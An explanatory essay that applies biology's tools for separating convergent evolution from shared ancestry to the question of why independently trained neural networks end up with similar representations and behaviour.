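# Do Independently Trained AI Systems Converge Because of the World or Because of Shared History?

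## The question and the terms borrowed from biology

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies and universities in several countries train such networks, often as rivals, yet the networks are more alike than one would expect from competing groups. Networks from different groups often encode the same word or picture in a similar internal form. They also make many of the same mistakes, and language models from competing firms tend to express similar values. Researchers disagree about what causes these similarities.

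The reason networks converge determines what to expect of the next one. Suppose ten language models agree on some question. If each reached the answer separately because the facts leave little room for another, an eleventh model will probably agree too, even if a different team trains it on different data. If all ten picked up the answer from the same web pages, their agreement is little more evidence than a single model's answer, and a model not trained on those pages could answer differently.

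The Platonic representation hypothesis, which is still debated, is the claim that capable models are approaching one shared picture of the world behind their data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) ranks the evidence by how much the models' training data differs. If models learn from the same data and the stronger models are more alike, the stronger ones may only be better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, and similarity between a model trained on text and one trained on images is stronger still.

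Biologists have faced a similar problem since the nineteenth century, when the anatomist Richard Owen distinguished similarity in function from similarity by descent. Their terms are useful here, with some adjustment.

### How a network is made

A network consists of many simple units, called artificial neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Developers choose the layout of units and connections, called the architecture, and start with random weights, called the initialization. A number called the seed determines these weights, so two runs with the same seed start with the same weights.

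Training then happens in small steps. At each step, the network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and a procedure called the optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

The longest stage of training a language model is usually pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with example conversations, feedback from people or other models, and rewards for answers that succeed. Some developers also use distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student can acquire a teacher's habits without being trained on the data that produced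 them.

When a trained network processes an input, each of its neurons becomes active to some degree. The list of these activity levels, usually read from one layer, is the network's representation of that input. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the twelfth neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Instead, they compare how the representations within each network relate to one another. As Quanta Magazine explains, they give both networks the same set of animal words and check whether "cat" lies close to "dog" and far from "jellyfish" in each. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

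### Sharks, dolphins and hooves

Sharks are fish, and dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land, yet the two have much the same body shape. Biologists call this convergence, which means that groups with different starting points independently evolved similar features. *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas* (Motani and Shimada, 2023) examines four groups that evolved this shape: tunas, the shark family that includes the porbeagle, modern whales (including dolphins), and the later ichthyosaurs, which were marine reptiles. All four have a spindle-shaped body and a crescent tail fin on a narrow, jointed stem.

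The likeness extends to the skeleton. The widest vertebra in these swimmers averaged 9.1% of the length of the tail stem, against 4.9% in the animals chosen for comparison. But the skeletons also differ in detail. A shark's spine runs into the upper lobe of the tail fin and an ichthyosaur's into the lower lobe, as one would expect of lineages that evolved the same design independently.

Horses, cattle, pigs, deer and giraffes all have hooves. On the standard account, as in the Florida Museum's *Amazing Feets*, hoofed mammals form a clade, a group whose members share a common ancestor, and they have hooves because they inherited them. Biologists call this kind of similarity homology; a plainer name is "shared ancestry". The even-toed hoofed mammals alone include more than 190 living species, but they count as one case when we ask how often hooves evolved.

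Both examples are less simple than they look. In *Evolutionary Transitions in the Fossil Record of Terrestrial Hoofed Mammals*, Prothero (2009) writes that the earliest whales had small hooves and lost them as their forelimbs became flippers. Dolphins therefore belong to the hoofed mammals by descent, although they have no hooves. Hoof-like feet also do not all come from the same ancestor. In *Oldest fossil remains of the enigmatic pig-footed bandicoot show rapid herbivorous evolution*, Travouillon (2016) describes an extinct Australian marsupial with two toes on each forefoot, like a pig, and one on each hind foot, like a horse.

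Specialists have also mistaken convergence for inheritance. Anatomists used to group horses and rhinoceroses with elephants and their kin, partly because of their similar molars. Molecular evidence put the two groups on separate branches, and *Convergence of Afrotherian and Laurasiatherian Ungulate-Like Mammals* (Gheerbrant, Filippo and Schmitt, 2016) then used Moroccan fossils to show that a main cusp of the upper molars had a different origin in each group. Biologists now have formal tests that compare a trait with an independently established family tree.

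Parallel evolution, in which separate lineages change in the same direction from similar starting points, falls between the shark's case and the hoof's. Prothero counts at least three lines of rhinoceros that separately evolved into short-legged, barrel-chested animals resembling hippos. No sharp line divides parallel evolution from convergence. Parallel evolution matters a good deal for AI because two language models with the same architecture and overlapping data are much more like two rhinoceroses than like a shark and a dolphin.

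### What a convergence depends on

Constraint is a limit or bias on which variants development produces, and selection can only act on those variants. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and whales all have bodies built around a spine, and *Flexibility of Heterocercal Tails*, a study of shark and ichthyosaur swimming, attributes their resemblance to the same physics acting on "a relatively conserved vertebrate genome". Even this textbook case of convergence therefore involves shared ancestry.

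An outcome is contingent if it depends on particular earlier events or features. The spine, for example, could have been otherwise. It evolved once, and squid and lobsters, which hunt in the same sea without one, look nothing like sharks. *Contingency*, an essay from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, defines a feature X as contingent on an earlier feature Y if X would not have existed without Y in the ancestor.

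The essay's main example is trees. Tall woody plants evolved many times, which makes them look inevitable. But all of them are vascular plants, with tissue that conducts water, and vascular plants evolved only once, about 420 to 430 million years ago. The answer also depends on how "tree" is defined. If a tree must have growth rings, which excludes coconut palms and tree ferns, then trees depend on a later ancestor, the first seed plants. Claims that "models converge" have the same problem. Two networks may both place cats near dogs, while one places dogs closer to cats and the other places them closer to wolves. Whether the networks count as alike depends on how detailed the similarity has to be.

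Surroundings matter too. Palaeontologists know of no animal with the tuna-like body plan from before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, although sharks, reptiles and ray-finned fishes (the group that includes tunas) already existed. Motani and Shimada suggest that the fast open-water prey such animals hunt had to diversify first.

### The biological argument comes to AI

Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) discuss the sharks and the hooves in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. They imagine alien scientists who have digital models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history but know nothing of our physics. The aliens could probably work out a fair amount about water from the repeated appearance of the shark shape. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar argue that AI researchers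 are in much the same position, since they do not yet know the laws that shape minds, and that cases of convergence might reveal some of those laws.

The post describes convergence with three terms. A selection pressure is whatever favours some variants over others. It draws organisms toward an attractor state, and the basin is the set of starting points from which they are drawn there. For sharks and dolphins, the basin is hunting fish in water in a certain way, the attractor is their body shape, and the pressure comes from hydrodynamics and the need to swim fast and efficiently. Within a basin, one can predict the outcome with some confidence. The post acknowledges that it is hard to find where a basin ends, because every convergence depends on something, such as having a spine. It also uses the hoof to warn that a common trait is not necessarily convergent, since convergence requires several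 different origins to lead to nearly the same result.

Many arguments about AI risk assume a convergence of this kind, for instance that capable agents will seek power whatever their goals. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar think some of these basins may not extend to advanced AI. They point out that most animals are only weakly goal-directed, so explaining an animal's behaviour also requires knowing its instincts and habits.

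They agree that biology is very different from AI, but reply that evolution has searched through control algorithms and ways of processing information as well as through bodies. They conclude that a pattern found across distant species, and perhaps across cultures and technologies, probably reflects pressures that also act on AI. This is a reasonable reply about the difference in materials, but it does less to address the problem of inheritance. Most language models learned from the same text, or nearly the same, unlike crows and elephants, two of the post's examples of separately evolved intelligence. The hoof is therefore the more important of the post's two cases for anyone who studies language models.

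The post treats even the shark shape too simply. In *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019) simulated water flowing past digital models of nine ichthyosaurs and a bottlenose dolphin. The early, lizard-shaped ichthyosaurs produced about as little drag for their volume as the dolphin, and the later torpedo-shaped bodies did not reduce the energy needed for steady swimming. Larger size did, with a doubling of length cutting drag per unit of volume by about 55%. Changing from eel-like to mackerel-like swimming could also cut the energy needed by up to half. The simulations held each body rigid, so the shape may still help through the way the tail drives the animal. Hydrodynamics probably still caused the convergence, but less directly than the shape suggests, so the obvious explanation of a real convergence can be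 partly wrong.

### Five candidate causes

When the cause of a likeness is unknown, "similarity" is the safer word, and five causes are worth checking before anyone calls it convergence.

World structure means regularities in the things that the data describe. Materials science is a good place to look for its influence, because chemistry is the same in every laboratory. Researchers in this field use neural networks to predict the forces between atoms. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven such models, built by separate groups with different designs and data, arrange atomic environments in very similar ways and preserve the trends of the periodic table. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal* describes a comparison at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology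 of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, which had a similar result. However, much of the training data in this field comes from one family of approximate quantum calculations, so some of the agreement may reflect the approximation.

A common source is data, weights, a tokenizer (the software that cuts text into pieces for a model), outputs or a training recipe that more than one model uses. In 2023 a group at Stanford University built the chatbot Alpaca by taking the weights of Meta's LLaMA model and training them further on about 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. If Alpaca phrases an answer the way OpenAI's model does, copying is enough to explain the similarity.

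In neural networks, constraint comes from the architecture and the optimiser. A 2026 post, *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, takes an example from work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, but noise that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort's group gave the network each picture at several resolutions at once and required its answer to stay consistent across them. The network's categories then came much closer to human ones. An attack now had to colour an elephant green and add spikes to get it classified as a dinosaur. The post concludes that human-like visual categories are convergent, given photographs from the internet, but contingent on a design that links the different resolutions.

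AI systems can also converge because their developers share targets. Firms that sell assistants want much the same product, one that answers politely and declines to help build a weapon. Each firm rewards that behaviour in post-training and gets it, even where the corpora differ. This is real selection, but people set the criteria. Breeders on different continents can likewise produce similar sheepdogs because farmers everywhere want sheep herded.

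Finally, the likeness may be chance or an artefact of measurement. Minyoung Huh, one of the researchers behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, compared five vision models with 11 language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found more similarity among the more powerful models. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the hypothesis's four proponents, objected in Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions in this collection contain much the same information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words. The score is still meaningful, but some of the likeness may come from the test set.

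| Candidate cause | Counterpart among animals | Where to expect the likeness again |
|---|---|---|
| World structure | The resistance of water to anything that swims fast | In any capable model that learns about the same things |
| Common sources | The hooves of horses and cattle | In models that use the same data, weights, outputs or recipe |
| Constraint | A body that has to form around a spine | In models with the same architecture and optimiser |
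| Shared targets | Sheepdogs bred separately for the same work | Wherever developers want the same behaviour |
| Chance or artefact | Two animals that look alike only in outline | Nowhere in particular; another measure may remove it |

These causes can act together, as they do in the shark. A model may refuse to help with weapons partly because people in its training corpus condemn such help, and partly because a developer later rewarded it for refusing.

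### Training data as environment and inheritance

The main difficulty with the analogy is that the training data acts as both environment and inheritance. The corpus is a network's environment during training because it supplies the problems, and the loss rewards whatever solves them. In that role it resembles the sea in which swimming animals evolve. Unlike the sea, however, a corpus consists mostly of accounts by earlier people, written in languages they had inherited and with the world already sorted into categories. A model that learns from these accounts to distinguish dolphins from fish inherits a human classification rather than deriving one from the animals' anatomy.

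For this reason, the question "did the models learn it from the world or get it from us?" often has no clean answer. We can still separate concepts into layers, as *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* does with a thought experiment about aliens who land on Earth. Because the aliens live under the same physics, they should already have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of lasting objects. If they are also about our size and act in similar surroundings, they probably have categories like liquids, containers and paths. We should expect them to have the concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they study Earth or learn from human data.

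The next layer below the human one is the single corpus. Every large collection of text has features that come from how someone gathered it and that a corpus from another source would lack, such as a licence notice that recurs a million times, a forum whose members post more than everyone else, or an error that one website made and hundreds copied.

Regularities of physics should appear in almost any record, including one that a telescope or weather station makes without human comment. Regularities of human life and language should appear in any large body of human writing, whether Chinese or English, but not in the telescope's data. Regularities specific to one corpus appear only there. Two language models can therefore share much of their inheritance even if they were trained on none of the same documents. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a language model and a vision model, because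 people point cameras at what they find worth looking at.

The human layer is the awkward one because it mixes facts about the world with habits of recording. People pay for bread, and a model that learns this has learned world structure. People also write about plane crashes far more often than about safe landings, but that is a fact about writing. A text-trained model encounters both as patterns in sentences, and the training loss does not distinguish between them.

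### Copying between lineages

A lineage of models is a group linked by descent from common weights, data or outputs. Lineages can merge as well as branch. This makes them more like bacteria, which swap genes fairly freely, than animals, which get nearly all their genes from their parents. Alpaca, for example, started from one company's weights and was trained on outputs from another company's model, so it does not fit in a simple family tree.

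Designers also copy one another on purpose. Nearly every large language model uses the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017, or a close variant of it. The transformer makes some things easier to learn than others, which constrains each network from within. It is also shared ancestry across the industry, because most developers took the design from the same paper. *Contingency* concedes that for systems people and technology produce together, the line between a system's ancestors and its surroundings is much less clear than in biology.

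The process of change differs as well. Natural selection sorts a varied population, while gradient descent (the method optimisers use to adjust weights) calculates a change to a single network. The closest thing to a population in AI is the set of training runs and finished models that developers choose from, and they choose with a product and their competitors' products in mind. The essay *Genes did misalignment first* nonetheless treats natural selection and gradient descent as analogous, since both are optimisation algorithms. It cites conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which the same inputs would lead both to the same outputs.

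Multicellular life arose independently at least 11 times, according to the estimate Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar give. The leading language models come from a few firms that draw on the same papers and much of the same web data, so a biologist would hesitate to count them as separate origins. However, a developer can retrain a network with one factor changed, while nobody can rerun the evolution of whales that way.

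## How biologists separate selection, ancestry and constraint

Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of whales, so they infer the causes of a similarity from living species, fossils and family trees. They usually start by measuring the similarity without assuming a cause. Then they allow for relatedness, test whether selection favoured the trait and, if the organisms breed fast enough, repeat the evolution in a laboratory. A similarity can pass one of these tests and fail another.

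### Measuring the pattern first

Biologists do not agree on what "convergence" means. *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution* (Stayton, 2015) divides the definitions in use into pattern-based and process-based ones. Pattern-based definitions require only that the similarity evolved independently, while process-based definitions also require a particular cause, such as adaptation to similar conditions. Stayton recommends pattern-based definitions. A researcher who builds adaptation into the definition may overlook other causes or treat every convergent pattern as proof of adaptation.

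One of those other causes is chance, which biologists usually model as Brownian motion, the term for the jittering of particles in a fluid. In this model, a trait such as body length goes up or down by a small random amount in each generation, with no preferred direction. Nobody can predict where a given lineage will end up, but the expected variance grows in proportion to time, so a lineage that has evolved for four times as long will typically have moved twice as far from its starting point.

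Two lineages that evolve at random will sometimes become more alike. Stayton's *Is convergence surprising?* points out that researchers should therefore expect some convergence whenever they sample enough species. A tree of 100 species contains 4,950 pairs, and it would be odd if none of them had become more alike by chance. Chance convergence is more likely when researchers measure only one or two traits, because species then have fewer ways to differ.

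A long list of convergent species is weaker evidence than it seems. *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015) argues that such lists need a null model, a calculation of how much similarity would have arisen without the suspected cause. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, note that a group with more species has more opportunities for convergence, and an older group has had more time for it. They suggest comparing rates, such as convergent events per species, rather than raw counts.

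Stayton's main measure, C1, is the share of a past difference that two lineages have since closed:

C1 = 1 − (present distance ÷ greatest past distance)

"Distance" here means difference in the measured traits. Suppose the ancestors of two species were once 10 units apart and the living species are 3 units apart. Then C1 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, so the lineages have closed 70% of the gap. A value of 1 means the living species are identical in the measured traits, and a value of 0 means the lineages have never been further apart than they are today. Stayton's other new measure counts how many lineages have entered a chosen region of the space of possible traits, such as the one that torpedo-shaped swimmers occupy, so the count depends on where the researcher draws the region's border.

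To find out whether a C1 of 0.7 is high, researchers simulate Brownian motion on the same family tree, typically 1,000 times, and calculate C1 for the same two species in each simulation. If only 12 of the 1,000 runs reach 0.7, random wandering is a poor explanation. That result would rule out one model of chance, but it would not show that selection was responsible, because a shared constraint could also have brought the lineages together.

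C1 can also be high for lineages that have diverged, because the greatest past distance it uses can be between an early member of one lineage and a late member of the other. Suppose body length in one lineage increases from 1 to 5 to 10 units, while in another it increases from 2 to 6 to 12 at the same three times. The lineages were 1 unit apart at first and are 2 units apart now, so they have diverged. But the largest difference between any two points is 11, from 1 to 12, so C1 is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82, which looks like strong convergence.

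The revised Ct measures compare the two lineages only at matching times. In this example, the greatest past distance is then 1, so the revised score is 1 − 2/1, or −1. A negative score means divergence. The measures require a tree with dates and work best for species of similar geological age. Species with extreme traits still tend to score as strongly convergent.

Both versions rely on ancestral traits that nobody has measured. Researchers estimate them from the living species, the tree and an assumed model of evolution, so an error in any of these affects the score. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* (Castiglione, Serio and colleagues, 2019) lets users enter the traits of real fossils at these points in the tree instead. The paper's own test treats each species as an arrow in the space of traits and measures the angle between two arrows, where a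 small angle means similar proportions. It divides the angle by the evolutionary distance between the groups, because distant relatives should differ more, and then compares the result with those for 1,000 randomly drawn pairs from the same tree. In simulations, the test detected 95% of the convergent cases and raised a false alarm in about 5% of the others.

Even good tests for convergence can disagree. Laboury, Scheyer and colleagues (2023), in *High phenotypic plasticity at the dawn of the eosauropterygian radiation*, examined 36 species of Triassic marine reptile. One of them, *Wangosaurus*, belongs by descent to the pistosauroids but looks like a member of another group, the nothosauroids. The Ct measures, checked against 1,000 Brownian simulations, showed it converging with two nothosauroid species, but the angle test confirmed only one of the two. The tests make slightly different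 comparisons, since the Ct measures compare two species with their own ancestors, while the angle test compares them with what their relatedness would predict.

### Allowing for relatedness

Species are not independent data points, because related species can inherit the same traits from a common ancestor. Suppose a biologist plots swimming speed against tail fin height for every species available, to see whether the two go together. If one fast, tall-finned ancestor left fifty descendant species, the plot gains fifty points from what may have been a single event. The same problem arises when counting how many times hooves evolved.

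Joseph Felsenstein published the classic remedy, independent contrasts, in 1985. It compares the differences that arose after lineages split, rather than the species themselves. In an invented example, fish species A and B split from each other two million years ago, as did C and D. The two pairs share a common ancestor from nine million years ago.

| Species | Cruising speed (km/h) | Height of tail fin (cm) |
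|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 12 |
| D | 12 | 10 |

Across the four species, speed and fin height have a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Faster fish seem to have taller fins.

The contrasts show a different pattern. B is 2 km/h faster than A, and its fin is 2 cm shorter. Under Brownian motion, differences grow with the square root of time, so each difference is divided by the square root of the time in which it arose. A and B have had two million years each, or four million in total, so their differences are divided by 2, giving contrasts of +1 for speed and −1 for fin height. D and C give the same contrasts.

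The last contrast is between the two pairs. The estimated ancestor of A and B is their average, with a speed and fin height of 3, and the estimated ancestor of C and D has a speed and fin height of 11. The difference is 8 for both traits. Each ancestor lived seven million years after the first split, and Felsenstein's method adds one million years to each branch because the ancestors' traits are only estimates. The two branches therefore total 16 million years, and dividing 8 by the square root of 16 gives a contrast of +2 for both traits.

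The four species give three independent comparisons, (+1, −1), (+1, −1) and (+2, +2). Their correlation is only 0.33, measured from zero because the order of subtraction is arbitrary. Nearly all of the original trend came from one old split between a slow, short-finned pair and a fast, tall-finned pair, and within each pair the faster fish has the shorter fin.

Newer methods handle the same problem with a table of expected similarities. Mellon, Sterner and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Comparative Phylogenetics for Evolutionary Medicine* (2025) that the expected covariance of two species is proportional to the time their ancestors spent as one lineage. A and B shared seven of their nine million years, so under Brownian motion their traits should have a correlation of 7/9, or 0.78, through ancestry alone. A and C shared none of that time, so their expected correlation is zero. A regression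 can then account for these correlations, so that two closely related species do not count as two fully independent pieces of evidence.

Ancestry matters more for some traits than for others. Biologists often estimate its influence with a number called lambda, which is 0 if relatives resemble each other no more than strangers do and 1 if they resemble each other as much as Brownian motion predicts. In their analysis of cancer rates in mammals, Mellon and colleagues used a lambda of 0.46, so ancestry had some influence, but clearly less than Brownian motion predicts. The choice of method also matters. In their simulations, two tests for a trend that both allowed for relatedness had average error rates of 5.8% and 15.9%.

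Phylogenetic contrasts can show whether two traits changed together repeatedly, or changed together once and were inherited by many species, but they don't identify the cause. They also need a reliable tree, and a simple tree is the wrong model where lineages merge as well as branch.

### Looking for shared optima

Brownian motion has no destination. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model adds one, in the form of an optimum that pulls on the trait. At each step,

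change = α × (optimum − present value) + a random amount

α sets the strength of the pull. If α is 0.1 and the optimum is 20, a lineage at 10 moves up by 1 on average at the next step, while a lineage at 18 moves up by only 0.2. If α is zero, the pull disappears and the model becomes Brownian motion again.

In this model, convergence means that separate lineages have the same optimum. A program called SURFACE searches for such cases in two stages. It first adds optima to different branches of the tree, then merges optima on separate branches where the data do not justify keeping them apart. It judges what is justified using AIC, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra parameter. SURFACE counts two distant branches as convergent if it can merge their optima.

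Speed and Arbuckle warn that SURFACE assumes convergence comes from adaptation, so its output cannot be evidence that adaptation was the cause. Models with several optima also often fit better than simple ones even when the lineages assigned to a shared optimum have diverged, so a good fit does not establish convergence.

As Mellon and colleagues explain, biologists usually interpret the pull as selection that keeps a trait near its best value, but any restraining force would have the same effect. Selection can also produce a pattern that looks like Brownian motion, for instance if the best value itself drifts. Biologists therefore need another kind of evidence, besides the fitted curve, to tell whether selection was at work.

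### Did selection favour the trait?

Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, accepts that similar traits in similar environments often result from natural selection. But he argues that the pattern alone does not prove selection, because convergence can arise without any selection on the trait in question.

The number of toes on a salamander's foot depends partly on how many cells the embryo has available to build the limb. Species that became smaller, or whose cells became larger, had fewer of these cells, and many of them went from five toes to four. If a habitat favours small salamanders, the species living there may all have four toes because selection acted on their size. An observer could mistake this for evidence that four toes are useful in that habitat.

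A trait can also be older than its present use. Lizards that live on rocks tend to have flat heads, which presumably help them get into crevices. The Caribbean lizard *Anolis bartschi* lives on rocks and has a flat head, but it inherited that shape from ancestors that lived in trees. Biologists call a feature that is useful now but did not evolve for that use an exaptation. Methods that look only at change handle this case poorly, because the head did not change when the lizard moved to the rocks.

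A trait may also spread by chance in several species that happen to live in the same kind of place. Statistical tests limit the risk of mistaking this coincidence for selection, but a test at the usual 5% threshold will still give a false positive one time in twenty when the trait and the habitat are unrelated.

Losos wants direct evidence, and one way to get it is to change the environment and watch what happens. The ecologist John Endler noticed that guppies in Trinidad were more colourful in pools without predators. He moved guppies from pools with predators to predator-free pools upstream, and their descendants soon became more colourful, as he had predicted. Researchers can also measure which individuals in a wild population survive and breed, but this shows only that a trait helps now, not why it first evolved.

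Biologists can also test what a trait does. Several salamanders have independently evolved webbed feet, which might help them cling to smooth, wet surfaces. Some webbed species can do this, but many cannot, so clinging is unlikely to explain every case. Even when a trait improves an ability, the improvement may make no difference to survival. Anoles, a group of lizards, rarely jump as far as they can, so a longer maximum jump would probably do little for them.

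Some biologists reject such comparisons altogether. Arnold Kluge, a systematist, objected that every evolutionary change is a unique historical event, so the white fur of the Arctic fox and the white feathers of the ptarmigan are not two instances of the same thing. Losos answers that their effects can be compared even if their histories cannot. Biologists can measure whether each white coat hides the animal in snow better than the ancestral colour did. This seems right, and it also provides a way to group similarities by what they do as well as how they look.

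### Same genes, different explanations

Geneticists often find that separate lineages acquired the same trait through changes in the same gene, or even through the same mutation. Losos argues that this does not show that evolution had few options, and so does not make constraint the main cause. The same mutation may recur because no other mutation could have produced the trait, or because selection favored it over others that could have.

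To tell these explanations apart, biologists need to know which alternative traits can arise. They can look for rare variants within a population and in related species, or breed animals for the missing trait and see whether it appears. Adult centipedes, for example, never have an even number of leg pairs, not even as rare variants, so development probably cannot produce that trait. If an alternative does arise, or researchers can engineer one, they can test how well it performs.

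The line between constraint and selection is not always clear. If a variant forms in an embryo but kills it, one biologist could call that a developmental constraint and another could call it selection against the variant.

Bats and toothed whales show both causes at work. Both navigate by echoes and rely on prestin, an inner-ear protein that mammals need to hear high-pitched sounds. The two lineages independently acquired 14 identical changes in prestin, which Losos thinks are almost certainly adaptations. But both lineages began with a mammal's ear, and modifying it was the easiest route. An animal with a different kind of ear would probably have evolved a different kind of sonar. Losos writes that what counts as a constraint depends to some extent on the observer.

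Different genes can also lead to the same result. Arctic cod and the unrelated notothenioid fishes of the Antarctic evolved nearly identical antifreeze proteins from different genes. This is better evidence for the power of selection, because the original genes had so little in common.

The absence of convergence is just as easy to misread. Burrowing rodents all adapted to life underground, but they dig with their forelegs, hind legs or teeth, depending on the species. A biologist who compared only their forelegs would miss the shared adaptation. Wrasses, a family of reef fish, can produce the same suction with jaws that are built quite differently, so they converged in function but not in anatomy.

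### Replaying evolution

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding and replaying the tape of life. He doubted that anything like humans would reappear, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many studies that do it on a small scale, mostly with microbes.

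Gould used the idea of replaying evolution in two ways. Sometimes he meant starting again from the same conditions, and sometimes he meant changing a small detail at the start. These call for different experiments. In a parallel replay, researchers start several populations from one ancestor and let them evolve under the same conditions. In a historical difference experiment, they let populations diverge, then move them to a common environment to see whether the earlier differences persist.

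The best-known parallel replay is Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which he began in 1988 with 12 populations founded from a single ancestor. The populations live on a small daily ration of glucose, and his laboratory freezes a sample of each every 500 generations. By the 2018 review, they had passed 65,000 generations, and all 12 had evolved faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations had occurred in many of the same genes across populations, but rarely at the same position within a gene. Half of the populations had also evolved much higher mutation rates. Evolution was therefore highly repeatable in growth, fairly repeatable in the genes that changed and hardly repeatable in the individual mutations.

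The broth contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on it, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability by 2018, although it is highly beneficial in that broth.

The ability to use citrate might need a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might need earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, Zachary Blount and his colleagues revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change had therefore made it possible, or at least much more likely.

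Later work found that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but mutations for faster growth on glucose were so much more beneficial that bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted any citrate user. Once those mutations had spread, using citrate became harmful. It became slightly beneficial again only after further mutations, some of which seem to have been adaptations to acetate, a waste product of the bacteria's own metabolism. The environment stayed the same throughout, so no one could have predicted from it alone when citrate use would appear.

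In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues ran a historical difference experiment with the same 12 populations. After the populations had spent 2,000 generations on glucose, the researchers took one bacterium from each and used it to found three new populations. All 36 new populations then spent 1,000 generations on maltose, another sugar.

This design lets biologists separate adaptation, chance and history. In an invented example with two of the founders, one starts with a fitness of 0.7 on maltose and the other with 1.1. After 1,000 generations, the three populations from each founder have reached 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Adaptation is the rise in the overall average from 0.9 to 1.3. The spread within each trio is due to chance, since its members had the same founder and the same environment. History is any remaining difference between the trios' averages beyond what chance would produce. That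 difference was 0.4 at the start and is now zero. If the trio from the fitter founder had instead reached 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, the full 0.4 difference due to history would have remained.

The real populations behaved much like the first version. The founders differed greatly in their fitness on maltose, and their descendants rapidly became similar in fitness. However, Blount and colleagues note that in later experiments of this type, the effects of history often remained visible in the genes. Convergence was also less complete when the populations had been apart for longer or had adapted to conditions that differed more.

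### Natural replays on islands

For larger animals, the nearest thing to a replay is a set of similar places that different lineages have colonised. The anole lizards of the Caribbean are the standard example. On several large islands, separate lineages have evolved much the same set of types, such as long-legged species that live low on tree trunks and short-legged ones that live on twigs. Some experimental evidence supports the link between perch width and leg length. When researchers forced lizards to live on narrow perches, the populations evolved shorter limbs.

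But all anoles are close relatives, with much the same genes and the same way of developing. Blount and colleagues find that close relatives repeat each other's evolution more often than distant ones, and their survey of 51 laboratory studies tentatively supports this. Evolution may therefore be predictable within a group and still depend on the accident that produced the group. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of wood, woodpeckers with a beak and a long tongue. The aye-aye has no beak because it is a primate, so it uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

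Biologists rarely know how often convergence failed to happen. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but to judge how strong that tendency is, one would need to know how many lineages faced the same conditions and did not evolve them. It would be just as easy to list animals that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus.

### Searching genomes with a control

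When biologists cannot replay evolution, they can compare the genomes of species that share a trait and look for the genetic changes behind it. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (Allard and Kumar, 2026) reviews these searches. The main obstacle is random convergence. A genome has so many sites, each with so few possible states, that unrelated species end up with many of the same changes by chance.

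One scan compared proteins across mammals and reported signs of convergence between echolocating species at more than 200 places in the genome, including several hearing genes. Other researchers then applied the same method to echolocating bats and cows, which share no relevant trait, and found about as much convergence. The prestin result did not depend on that scan, and laboratory work on individual hearing genes supports it. But convergence in a few well-studied genes did not justify a claim about the whole genome.

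Later methods build the control into the design. One pairs each echolocating species with a close relative that does not echolocate, so that whatever the two inherited from their common ancestor cancels out. With this pairing, the genes that best predicted echolocation were strongly enriched for hearing genes. Another remedy is to ignore sites that change easily, but this can discard about 90% of the data.

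The genes biologists find also depend on the kind of change they search for. High-altitude birds have evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly, mostly through different changes in each species, so a search for identical changes would miss most of them. In mammals that returned to the sea, scans for identical changes found few genes, with no clear function in common. Scans for genes whose evolution had sped up or slowed down found hundreds, many of them related to skin, senses and muscle.

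Allard and Kumar warn that convergent traits probably have a shared genetic basis less often than the literature suggests, because journals prefer positive results. They also note that very few independent studies have compared the methods. A fair comparison would need complex traits whose genetic basis is already fully known, and even echolocation does not qualify.

Most of these methods have a counterpart for neural networks:

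| Method in biology | What it cannot show alone | Counterpart for networks |
|---|---|---|
| C1 or Ct, tested against simulated Brownian motion | Why the lineages became alike | A similarity score, compared with the score expected if the suspected cause were absent |
| Independent contrasts | Whether selection was the cause | Counting lineages of models instead of single models |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck models with shared optima | Whether the pull is selection | Checking whether networks with unlike starting points approach the same representation during training |
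| Direct tests of selection and function | Why the trait first arose | Changing the loss or reward, or removing a shared feature to see whether performance falls |
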